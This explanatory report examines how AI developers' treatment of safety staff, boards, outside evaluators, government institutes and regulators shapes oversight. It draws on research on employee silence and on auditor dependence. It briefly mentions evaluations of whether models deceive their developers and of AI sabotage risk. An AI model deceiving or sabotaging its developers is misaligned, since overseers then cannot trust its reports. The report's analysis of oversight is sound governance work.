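# How AI developers' treatment of auditors, regulators and safety staff affects oversight

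## Who checks an AI developer, and what do they depend on it for?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their own safety staff and board members check them, as do outside organisations that test models, government institutes, and regulators. In this report, an "overseer" is anyone who does this checking.

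Outside oversight of AI developers is new. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal with more than forty authors, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judge that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Most of what an overseer knows about a frontier model comes, directly or indirectly, from the company that built it, so how a company treats its overseers can change what they find out.

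### The overseers and their powers

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can compel | Who pays it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety staff | Models, logs and plans, within company permissions | Nothing by right; they have to persuade managers | The developer | The developer |
| Board safety committee (OpenAI's) | What the company reports to its directors | Safety measures, up to stopping a release | Nobody, by one account: members are volunteers | The nonprofit board it belongs to |
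| Outside evaluators | What their contract grants | Nothing | Developers, donors or their own funds | The developer, by ending the arrangement |
| Government AI institute (US) | What developers agree to hand over | Nothing so far | Taxpayers | The government; a developer can also decline to take part |
| Regulators (US states) | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Disclosure and reporting, backed by fines | Taxpayers | Elected officials |

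Internal safety staff do most of the checking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which comes from the developers' own industry body, describes two stages. Company teams first test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, such as substantial help with developing chemical or biological weapons. If it has, they add safeguards and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum says outsiders complement this work rather than replace it. Internal staff are the closest to the evidence but also the easiest to overrule, because the company sets their budget, can dismiss them, and decides whether to act on their findings. Brundage and colleagues point to pressure on safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

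A board has more authority but less information. OpenAI's arrangement is unusually well documented because two state attorneys general negotiated over it when the company restructured in 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the terms. A nonprofit controls the for-profit company, and it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not a member of the for-profit board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Fortune (2025) noted that Kolter is the only person besides the state's attorney general named in California's memorandum with OpenAI.

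The committee has used its power at least once. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows the restructuring, reports Kolter's testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had delayed model releases. But 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, described the committee as four part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. A group that small can stop a release if it knows of a reason to, but it is poorly placed to look for one and probably relies on information from management and the company's safety staff.

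Outside evaluators test a developer's models or review its claims about risk without belonging to the company. METR, a nonprofit that assesses how capable and how risky AI agents are, is among the best known. A contract determines what an evaluator can see. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version of it, and access to its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. Some terms have since become more generous. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Evaluators who work inside a developer on such terms are called embedded evaluators.

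Evaluators are funded in several ways. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its embedded work, while the nonprofits it has discussed pilots with would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A proposal in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and would have developers pay into a common fund instead. Whoever pays, the developer chooses the evaluator, a concern experts raised in a Reuters story carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that developers can also limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations.

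Government AI institutes test models with public money. The American one is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave the centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which testers need to see what a model can do at its worst.

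This access is deep, but the centre cannot require it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for voluntary government testing and expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

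The main threat to a public institute's position comes from its own government. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In April a new director had lost the job within days of getting it. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would politicise its findings, while others thought it might bring the centre prominence and money. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more support, so it is not always the developer that weakens an overseer.

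Only regulators can fine a developer for failing to disclose information. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Under the law, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the state trusts developers, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk controls and disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers public bodies to check the claims. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The lawyer Tam notes in *United States* that Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028. A bill introduced in Congress in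 November 2026 would compel developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. As of that month, it was still in committee.

Even when the law requires a developer to report incidents, someone inside the company has to notice an incident and decide that it meets the legal definition before a regulator hears of it.

### Evaluation and audit

Testing and auditing are easily confused, but they allow outsiders to draw different conclusions. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models and systems, or of the organisations that operate them. They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An audit gives assurance that the stated information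 is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for hacking ability before release. The test is an evaluation. An auditor would ask whether the developer ran it on the version it released, whether the test was sound, and whether anyone acted on the result.

After early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, METR had to correct the impression that it had audited the models: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations because it was done under non-disclosure agreements, which gave METR neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. METR also said that nobody had formally expected the results to inform a decision about release, and that it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Its testers never saw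 the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the model (train it further) to bring out hidden abilities.

METR's role has grown since that statement was made. Brundage and colleagues count its later review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Three of them work at METR, so this is partly a judgement on their own organisation. They also say that full frontier AI auditing did not exist as of December 2025. Most evaluators then had the same access as ordinary users, and few looked at how a company governs its risks.

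The gap remained in late 2026. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors that November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but objected that none of the planned assessments would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is central to an audit as defined above. The Frontier Model Forum's paper on third-party assessment had also left auditing out of its scope.

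### What cooperation supplies

Most of these checks depend on the developer's cooperation because the developer holds the evidence. Its computers store the frontier model, the records of its training and the logs of what it did when employees used it, and the people who can explain those records work for the developer. Anyone can test the public product, and such testing has found real faults, but outsiders can learn little from it about a model that the company uses only internally. The company also can't simply publish everything. Anthropic argues that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. This is a fair point, but it is also convenient for the company, which decides what information to withhold on those grounds.

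Outside assessors therefore need a developer's permission to examine its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "inviting external experts" to test its models. The Frontier Model Forum lets developers decide when, and in how much depth, it is most useful to engage assessors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* reviews the risks from AI agents inside developers. In the pilot exercise behind the report, METR could examine the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because those four companies took part.

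Cooperation supplies four separate things, and a developer can be generous with one while it withholds another.

**Information** is what the developer tells an overseer, such as test results, incident reports and answers to questions. In its June evaluation, for example, METR could use OpenAI's updated questionnaire answers only as far as it trusted them or could check them.

**Access** means the models, documents, systems and staff that the overseer is allowed to examine for itself. The railfree model was an example. Access lets an overseer test claims independently and find things it would not have thought to ask about, such as a log it did not know existed.

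Overseers depend on the developer for **time**, which is easy to overlook. Under the OpenAI agreements that thezvi describes, Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people inside the company for four months. Transluce's agreement gives it six weeks for its first assessment of the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Even with excellent access, an overseer with only a few days before launch may manage only a shallow test, and its finding may arrive after the decision it was meant to inform.

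**Candour** is the willingness of people inside the company to say what they think, even about things nobody asked them. An engineer might mention that a safety test ran on an outdated version of the model, or that a reassuring chart leaves out the worst week. A law can force a company to file a report and can protect employees who speak up, but it cannot make them volunteer their doubts.

Auditors cannot yet do without a developer's candour. At the lower assurance levels set out by Brundage and colleagues, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. Until that changes, outsiders' conclusions about a frontier developer will depend partly on the good faith of the developer and its staff.

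### Alienation and capture

The relationship between a developer and its overseers can fail in two ways. One is alienation, in which the developer punishes, sidelines, fights or withholds resources from an overseer until their working relationship breaks down and information, access, time or candour is lost. Either side can cause the break. A company may shut out an evaluator after it publishes something awkward, or employees may stop confiding in a safety team after seeing management ignore it.

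Capture means that an overseer has come to serve the interests of the organisation it oversees. It can happen without a bribe. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may soften its wording, and a government tester may hope for a future job at the company. Tom's Guide reports that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic when it became an embedded evaluator there. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

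People also move between AI developers and those who oversee them. Of those who wrote or advised on the Carnegie report about California's law, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under that law. These moves show that the pool of qualified people is small and that an overseer may well be assessing a past or future employer, though they don't show that this affected anyone's judgement.

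Capture destroys an overseer's independence, the freedom to reach and publish an unwelcome finding without losing pay, access or position. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Those conditions address pay more than access, since a developer can still withdraw access from an evaluator that takes none of its money.

Efforts to prevent alienation can lead to capture, and vice versa. Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and they will learn things that no outsider could. They also have more to lose if the relationship deteriorates. An overseer without such access avoids that pressure but may learn little worth reporting. The following sections examine the evidence on how much damage alienation and capture each do in practice, starting with the mechanisms and the record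 of older industries, then turning to AI developers.

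## How can the way overseers are treated weaken oversight?

Oversight can prevent harm only if someone notices a problem and reports it, and someone with the power to act believes the report and acts on it. Treating overseers badly can make any of these four steps fail. Most of the research on how this happens comes from hospitals, factories and offices, so applying it to AI developers takes some inference.

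### Noticing a problem

Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, opened a 1996 paper on hospital drug errors with the case of a patient recovering from heart surgery. A bag of lidocaine had been hung in place of heparin. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of the paper, an evening nurse noticed the mistake more than 24 hours after the patient was admitted, when at least six health professionals had already shared responsibility for the patient. Edmondson argued that failing to notice an error matters as much as making it.

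Faults in a frontier model are easy to miss, and few people are in a position to see them. A developer can therefore weaken oversight without punishing anyone for reporting a fault or suppressing a finding, by making faults harder to find. It can leave the safety team out of the meetings where plans change, give it too little computing power to repeat a test, or hand a model to an outside evaluator two days before launch.

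The people who are best at noticing problems may also leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, arguing or protesting, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice time to work. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained most effectively.

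Resignations are a particular worry for AI developers because qualified safety researchers are scarce and can probably find other work. Suppose the three most sceptical members of a ten-person safety team resign after management overrules them, and the company replaces them within a month. An assessor who counted staff would see no change. But the new members wouldn't know which results looked odd last year, and they might be less willing to object once they learned that management had overruled the people they replaced.

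An outside evaluator that wants access to the developer's next model may stay but ask for less, dropping the requests most likely to start an argument. The next section covers research on financial auditors, which gives some idea of how strongly dependence on a client affects judgement.

### Reporting it

In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of their 2000 paper, Morrison and Milliken use the term "organisational silence" for when employees across an organisation know about its problems but don't tell their superiors. They argue that employees keep quiet when they come to believe that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. They cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

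Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from a range of industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% had stayed silent about a concern at work, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would see them negatively, which would damage relationships they valued. Forty interviews can't show how often serious faults go unreported, but they suggest that safety staff may withhold concerns even if nobody threatens them, if they learn that colleagues will think of them as difficult.

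Willingness to speak up varies between teams with the same employer. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, attributed this to psychological safety, "a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Members of a psychologically safe team are confident that the others won't embarrass, reject or punish them for speaking up. Psychological safety differs from cohesiveness, which can make a group less willing to disagree. It also doesn't require lax standards. Hannes Leroy, who led a survey of 54 Belgian nursing teams, says in Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk* that a climate of safety needs leaders both to put safety protocols first and to respond constructively to errors.

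Edmondson surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. People who used or observed the teams' work rated them separately. Teams with more psychological safety did more learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. Psychological safety accounted for about 63% of the variation between teams when members rated their own learning behaviour, and about 35% when observers rated it. The lower figure is safer to use, because people who like their team may rate it highly on everything. These are correlations, so they can't prove that feeling safe caused the learning behaviour.

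Edmondson's earlier hospital study is more relevant to reporting because investigators used more than one method to find errors. Across eight units in two hospitals, units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have higher rates of detected drug errors. The correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Edmondson had expected better-led units to have fewer errors. She attributed the result to well-led units being more willing to report their errors.

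Two findings support her explanation. For errors that investigators knew of only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For those they also found by reading patients' charts, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said her manager made her feel "on trial".

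Edmondson's sample of eight units was very small, and she acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors that were detected. A later survey of more than 650 nurses and nurse managers, which PSNet's *A study of error reporting by nurses* (2023) summarises, also linked speaking up to psychological safety and to leaders who include their staff.

An organisation may report few incidents because it is safe or because its staff are afraid to report them. Self-reporting can miss nearly all errors. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* cites a comparison at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found 1,000 errors for every one that staff reported. So a regulator that receives no incident reports from a frontier developer has learned very little about how safe the developer's models are.

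### How one dismissal can silence several people

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five employees know of the same fault in a model and each decides separately whether to report it, with probability 0.3. The chance that all five stay silent is 0.7^5, or about 17%, which leaves an 83% chance of at least one report. The company will probably hear about the fault even though each employee is unlikely to report it. If each reports with probability 0.1 instead, the chance of at least one report falls to 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%.

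The chance that at least two of the five report the fault falls faster, from about 47% to about 8%. This matters because managers can dismiss one complaint more easily than two.

These calculations assume that the five employees decide independently, which is unrealistic because they share managers, talk to each other and know what happened to the last person who complained. In Edmondson's manufacturing study, about 39% of the variation in individual ratings of psychological safety came from differences between teams. Morrison and Milliken describe how an employee might voice dissent and soon afterwards miss an expected promotion. Some colleagues conclude that the dissent was the reason, and as the story spreads, many people come to believe that the company punishes critics.

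The story can have this effect even if it is false. Retaliation is harm done to someone because they raised a concern, and a chilling effect is the silence of others who have seen retaliation or believe they have. Morrison and Milliken think shared beliefs of this kind form most easily among people who are alike, depend on each other's work and stay together for a long time. Many AI safety teams probably meet the first two conditions.

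A visible dismissal can therefore lower all five probabilities at once. Even when the average probability stays at 0.3, shared fear makes it less likely that anyone reports. Suppose each employee would report with probability 0.5 when the mood at the company is good and 0.1 when it is bad, and each mood occurs half the time. The chance of at least one report is then about 69%, compared with 83% if each employee decided independently with probability 0.3. If all five always did the same thing, it would be 30%, the same as with a single witness. A developer that counts its hundreds of safety-minded employees as a safeguard assumes that they won't all become afraid at the same time.

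The damage may also be hard to undo. Morrison and Milliken say that it is extremely hard to regain people's trust in a system once they have lost it, and that employees may respond cynically when management finally asks for honest feedback.

### Believing the report

Managers may reject a report that reaches them. According to Morrison and Milliken, people often feel threatened by negative feedback and ignore it, call it inaccurate or attack the credibility of whoever gave it. Managers see criticism from subordinates as less accurate and less legitimate than criticism from above. When employees object to a planned change, managers may assume that those employees feel personally threatened or don't understand the change, and may give little attention to the possibility that it's a bad idea.

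Mistreatment gives managers another excuse to dismiss warnings. If management has shut a safety researcher out of meetings, anyone who wants to dismiss the researcher's next warning can point to that grievance. A company can also attribute findings to hostility when they come from an evaluator that has complained publicly about its access, or from a regulator whose rules the company has fought. Employees can lose credibility merely by speaking up. In the model that Milliken and colleagues developed from their interviews, the social consequences of raising a concern can deprive employees of the influence they would need to get it resolved.

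Managers are sometimes right to be sceptical of a warning, but that is a reason to check it. A person with a grievance may exaggerate, and someone who predicts disaster before every launch gives little information about any particular one. But a log showing that a safety test failed is just as informative if the employee who produces it hates the company.

Morrison and Milliken warn that top managers may also be unaware that they lack information, and may take silence as a sign of consensus and success. If a board asks whether anyone objects to releasing a model and nobody answers, it may conclude that the model is safe when staff have concerns but are afraid to raise them.

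### Getting something done about it

A warning can fail if nobody who believes it has the authority to act on it. Internal safety staff and outside evaluators usually lack that authority. A company can weaken their position further by placing a safety team under the executive whose product it checks, or by driving out the one senior person who would have insisted on a delay.

Failing to act on reports is also likely to discourage later ones. Edmondson proposed that people would reveal their errors if they believed both that their team wouldn't reject them and that it could use the information. Her evidence on the value of confidence in the team was mixed. After she accounted for psychological safety, this confidence did not help explain members' own ratings of learning behaviour, but it still helped explain observers' ratings.

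Hospital data also support the idea that people report when they expect a response. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study based on a large survey of hospital staff. Staff perceptions of how often colleagues reported errors were most closely associated with feedback about errors and with organisational learning, which suggests that staff report more when they see someone take reports seriously. Some managers in the survey didn't seem to recognise how much it mattered that staff saw them as supportive.

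*Employee silence in health care* (2023) attributes the disappointing results of programmes that encourage health workers to speak up to an unsupportive professional and organisational culture. Part of the reason may be that managers disbelieve or fail to act on many reports. In the earlier example of five employees, if managers believed half of the reports they received and acted on half of those they believed, an 83% chance of a report would become a 21% chance of action. A hotline that made a report certain would raise the chance of action only to 25%. If employees saw that three out of four reports led to no action, they would probably stop using the hotline.

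### How hostility can strengthen oversight

A company that mistreats its critics turns well-informed people against it. Employees who hope for a promotion have a reason to keep quiet, but they lose that reason if they are dismissed. Former employees can talk to journalists, complain to regulators or testify in court, and they know which documents to ask for. Even if a dismissal frightens colleagues into silence, it might bring out more information than the whole group would otherwise have volunteered.

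Hirschman's later work supports this argument. Hirschman (1993) found that emigration and mass demonstrations worked together to bring down East Germany's communist regime in 1989, although exit and voice had mostly looked like alternatives because people who left were lost to the protest. A resignation from an AI developer could similarly strengthen protest among the remaining staff if it convinced them that something was badly wrong. Hirschman also recognised that the burden of voice can become a benefit, since people who are angry enough may want to protest even when it takes time and money.

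*Taking Voice Seriously*, a recent reply to Hirschman, argues that limited opportunities to leave can encourage people to act together, and that leaders can learn from their complaints where they have gone too far and what needs to change. On this account, leaders can be expected to respond both when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, and problems arise between those extremes. Safety staff at AI developers may well be in that middle position, because enough of them can leave to reduce the number of critics, but perhaps too few leave at once to force management to respond.

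Distrust can also improve inspections. An overseer who suspects a developer will ask for the raw logs of a test and look for something to check them against, while a trusting one may accept the developer's summary. A public fight can attract legislators who would otherwise have ignored the company. By this reasoning, a developer that never quarrels with its overseers is more worrying than one that often quarrels with them, because it may have captured them.

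These are good reasons not to treat a friendly relationship as proof that oversight works. But leaks and testimony replace only part of the candour that a company loses. They often come after a model's release, and court testimony can take years. People who leak also tend to choose matters that are dramatic and easy to prove, whereas much safety work starts from small doubts, such as a test result that looks slightly too good. A former employee may give the public a detailed account of how the company used to work, but that knowledge goes out of date, and the employee is no longer there to raise objections in the years that follow.

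### When each effect should dominate

How much a company's hostility weakens outside oversight depends mainly on whether the overseers need its permission. An inspector who can enter a plant and demand its records by law loses little when managers turn hostile, and has more reason to look closely. Most outside evaluators at frontier developers work under voluntary agreements, so they may lose access if the developer turns hostile. For now, hostility probably makes outside overseers lose more evidence than they gain by being more suspicious.

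Whether retaliation silences employees depends largely on whether anyone outside the company can protect them, understand their evidence and act on it. If a dismissed researcher takes evidence to a capable regulator and wins, colleagues learn that speaking up can work, but they learn the opposite if the researcher only loses a career. Outside disclosure suits lasting practices that leave documents behind, such as hiding incidents from a regulator. If a model due to launch within days has a fault, somebody inside the company has to speak up before the launch.

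The number of leaks is a poor measure of which effect is larger, because a leaker makes the news and an engineer who keeps quiet doesn't. Edmondson's comparison of voluntary reports with patients' charts suggests a better test. After a developer visibly punishes a critic, researchers could compare the number of problems that staff report with the number that turn up in a check that doesn't rely on anyone's willingness to speak, such as an outside review of a random sample of logs. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

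| What happened after the punishment | Reports inside the company | Problems found by the separate check | Disclosures outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff became afraid to speak | Fall | Stay level or rise | Stay level or fall |
| Critics went outside, and pressure from there got problems fixed | Fall | Fall, after the disclosures | Rise |
| The company became safer for other reasons | Fall | Fall | Stay level or fall |

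If outside disclosures rise but the separate check still finds as many problems as before, hostility toward overseers has increased publicity without improving oversight. A disclosure made after an accident also comes too late to prevent it.

Whether distrust helps an inspector find more problems depends on both how many they find per day and how many days they get. Suppose a trusting inspector finds three problems a day over ten days, for a total of 30. A distrustful inspector finds four a day, but the developer cuts the visit to five days, so the total falls to 20.

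Outsiders would struggle to run either test on a frontier developer today. The developer controls both the number of concerns that staff have raised and the logs for a separate check, so a company that shuts out its overseers can also stop anyone else from measuring the effect.

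## What happens when auditors depend on the companies they audit?

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared auditors' pollution reports in the Indian state of Gujarat with readings that independent engineers took at the same plants soon afterwards. Outsiders can't yet run this kind of separate check on frontier AI developers. For a random half of the plants, the researchers also changed how auditors got their work and their pay. Most research on auditors has to compare companies that already differ from each other, so this experiment gives unusually strong evidence of how depending on a client affects auditors.

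### How plants bought clean reports

The High Court of Gujarat set up the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Each plant with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an outside auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

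The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

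The engineers' unannounced visits to plants under this system showed how false the reports were. For airborne particles, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit. If plants had really been ending up just below the limit by spending no more on cleaning than they had to, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. Across all pollutants, about 44 of every 100 readings truly exceeded the limit, and auditors reported only about 15.

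### What changed when plants lost control of the auditor

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. For the 233 plants in the treatment group, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
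- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. In the treatment group, about 38 of every 100 readings truly exceeded the limit, and auditors reported about 33 of them. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still recorded airborne particles just below the limit at 39% of plants in the treatment group, while the back-checks found this at 14%.

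In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported violations more often at plants assigned to them than at plants that had chosen them. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). This estimate is less secure than the one for false reports because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few control plants. Capping those readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

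Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern, since plants slightly above the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

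The treatment group received the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and pay for accuracy. There is weaker evidence on two of them. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at control plants, which suggests the prospect of checks mattered on its own.

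Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who faced no back-checks could keep the higher fee and go on inventing readings, and if companies still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. So the experiment doesn't show that a common fund for evaluators, like the one an article in Tech Policy Press proposed for AI, would produce honest reports by itself.

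### Bias without corruption

An auditor who makes up a reading knows the report is false. Audits of large companies rarely present such a clear choice, because accounting rules leave a lot to judgement. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that most professionals who slant their conclusions don't realise they are doing it. The paper calls this process "moral seduction".

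In the United States, a company's managers could hire and fire its auditor, auditors often went on to work for their clients, and accounting firms sold consulting to the companies they audited. By 1999, 66% of the major firms' revenue came from services other than auditing. This dependence can bias auditors' judgment, because people with a stake in an answer tend to look for evidence that supports it and to judge contrary evidence more harshly. Auditors also start from accounts the client has already prepared, and people are more willing to approve someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves.

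Moore and colleagues describe how this could escalate over four years. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor says nothing because an objection would cast doubt on last year's approval. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are both hiding what they did. At every stage, speaking up would certainly hurt the auditor right away, while staying silent only risks disgrace later. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

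Experimental evidence supports the first step. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they worked for an outsider considering investing in it. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the potential investor. The auditors' experience made no difference to the results.

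An eight-point gap is modest, and no real accounts were at stake. But a line about who the client was was enough to produce it. Nobody offered the auditors a fee for approval or introduced them to a client. They also had unusual reasons to be careful, since they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In a further experiment, 112 paid volunteers played the buyers and sellers of a company and their advisers. Afterwards the advisers estimated the company's value in a report only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if they came close to a panel of experts' valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, a gap of nearly $8 million. When asked how far their role had shifted their estimates, sellers' advisers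 said about $0.9 million upwards and buyers' advisers about $0.1 million downwards, which accounts for only roughly $1 million of the gap.

The advisers' financial incentive (a fixed fee, a share of the gains or the hope of future business) made no detectable difference, though with only 56 advisers the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In a third experiment, all the advisers earned a fixed fee, and their private estimates still differed by about $5 million depending on which side they had served.

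These results seem to conflict with those from Gujarat, where better incentives removed most of the false reporting. This may be because a pollution auditor who wants to be accurate can record a reading, while someone valuing a company has to rely on judgement that their role has already influenced. If so, incentives work well against invented data but less well against slanted judgement. The size of the incentives may also matter, since the volunteers' bonus was only a few dollars, while the Gujarat auditors' income was at stake. And because plants in the treatment group didn't choose their auditors, the auditors may not have thought of them as clients.

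Nelson, a critic of the case for reform, wanted to trust the profession and collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk. Nelson's call for more data had some merit. Moore and colleagues themselves acknowledged in 2006 that there was only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors harmed audits, and that studies of consulting fees had conflicting results. The Gujarat experiment has since strengthened the case for reform, but it can't show how often bias spoils the audit of a large company.

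### Shopping for an opinion

A company that expects criticism can look for a more accommodating auditor, which accountants call opinion shopping. This is hard to detect because a troubled company may get a bad opinion from its new auditor too, and researchers can't see what the old one would have written. In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, Lennox (2000) estimated how likely each British company was to get an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it switched. He found that companies tended to choose whichever option made an unfavourable opinion less likely.

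In *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, Lennox (2002) applied the method to American companies from 1996 to 1998. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of auditor dismissals, so a dismissal alone is weak evidence of opinion shopping. Dismissals with this motive came later in the reporting period than others, perhaps because by then managers had a better idea of what the auditor would conclude.

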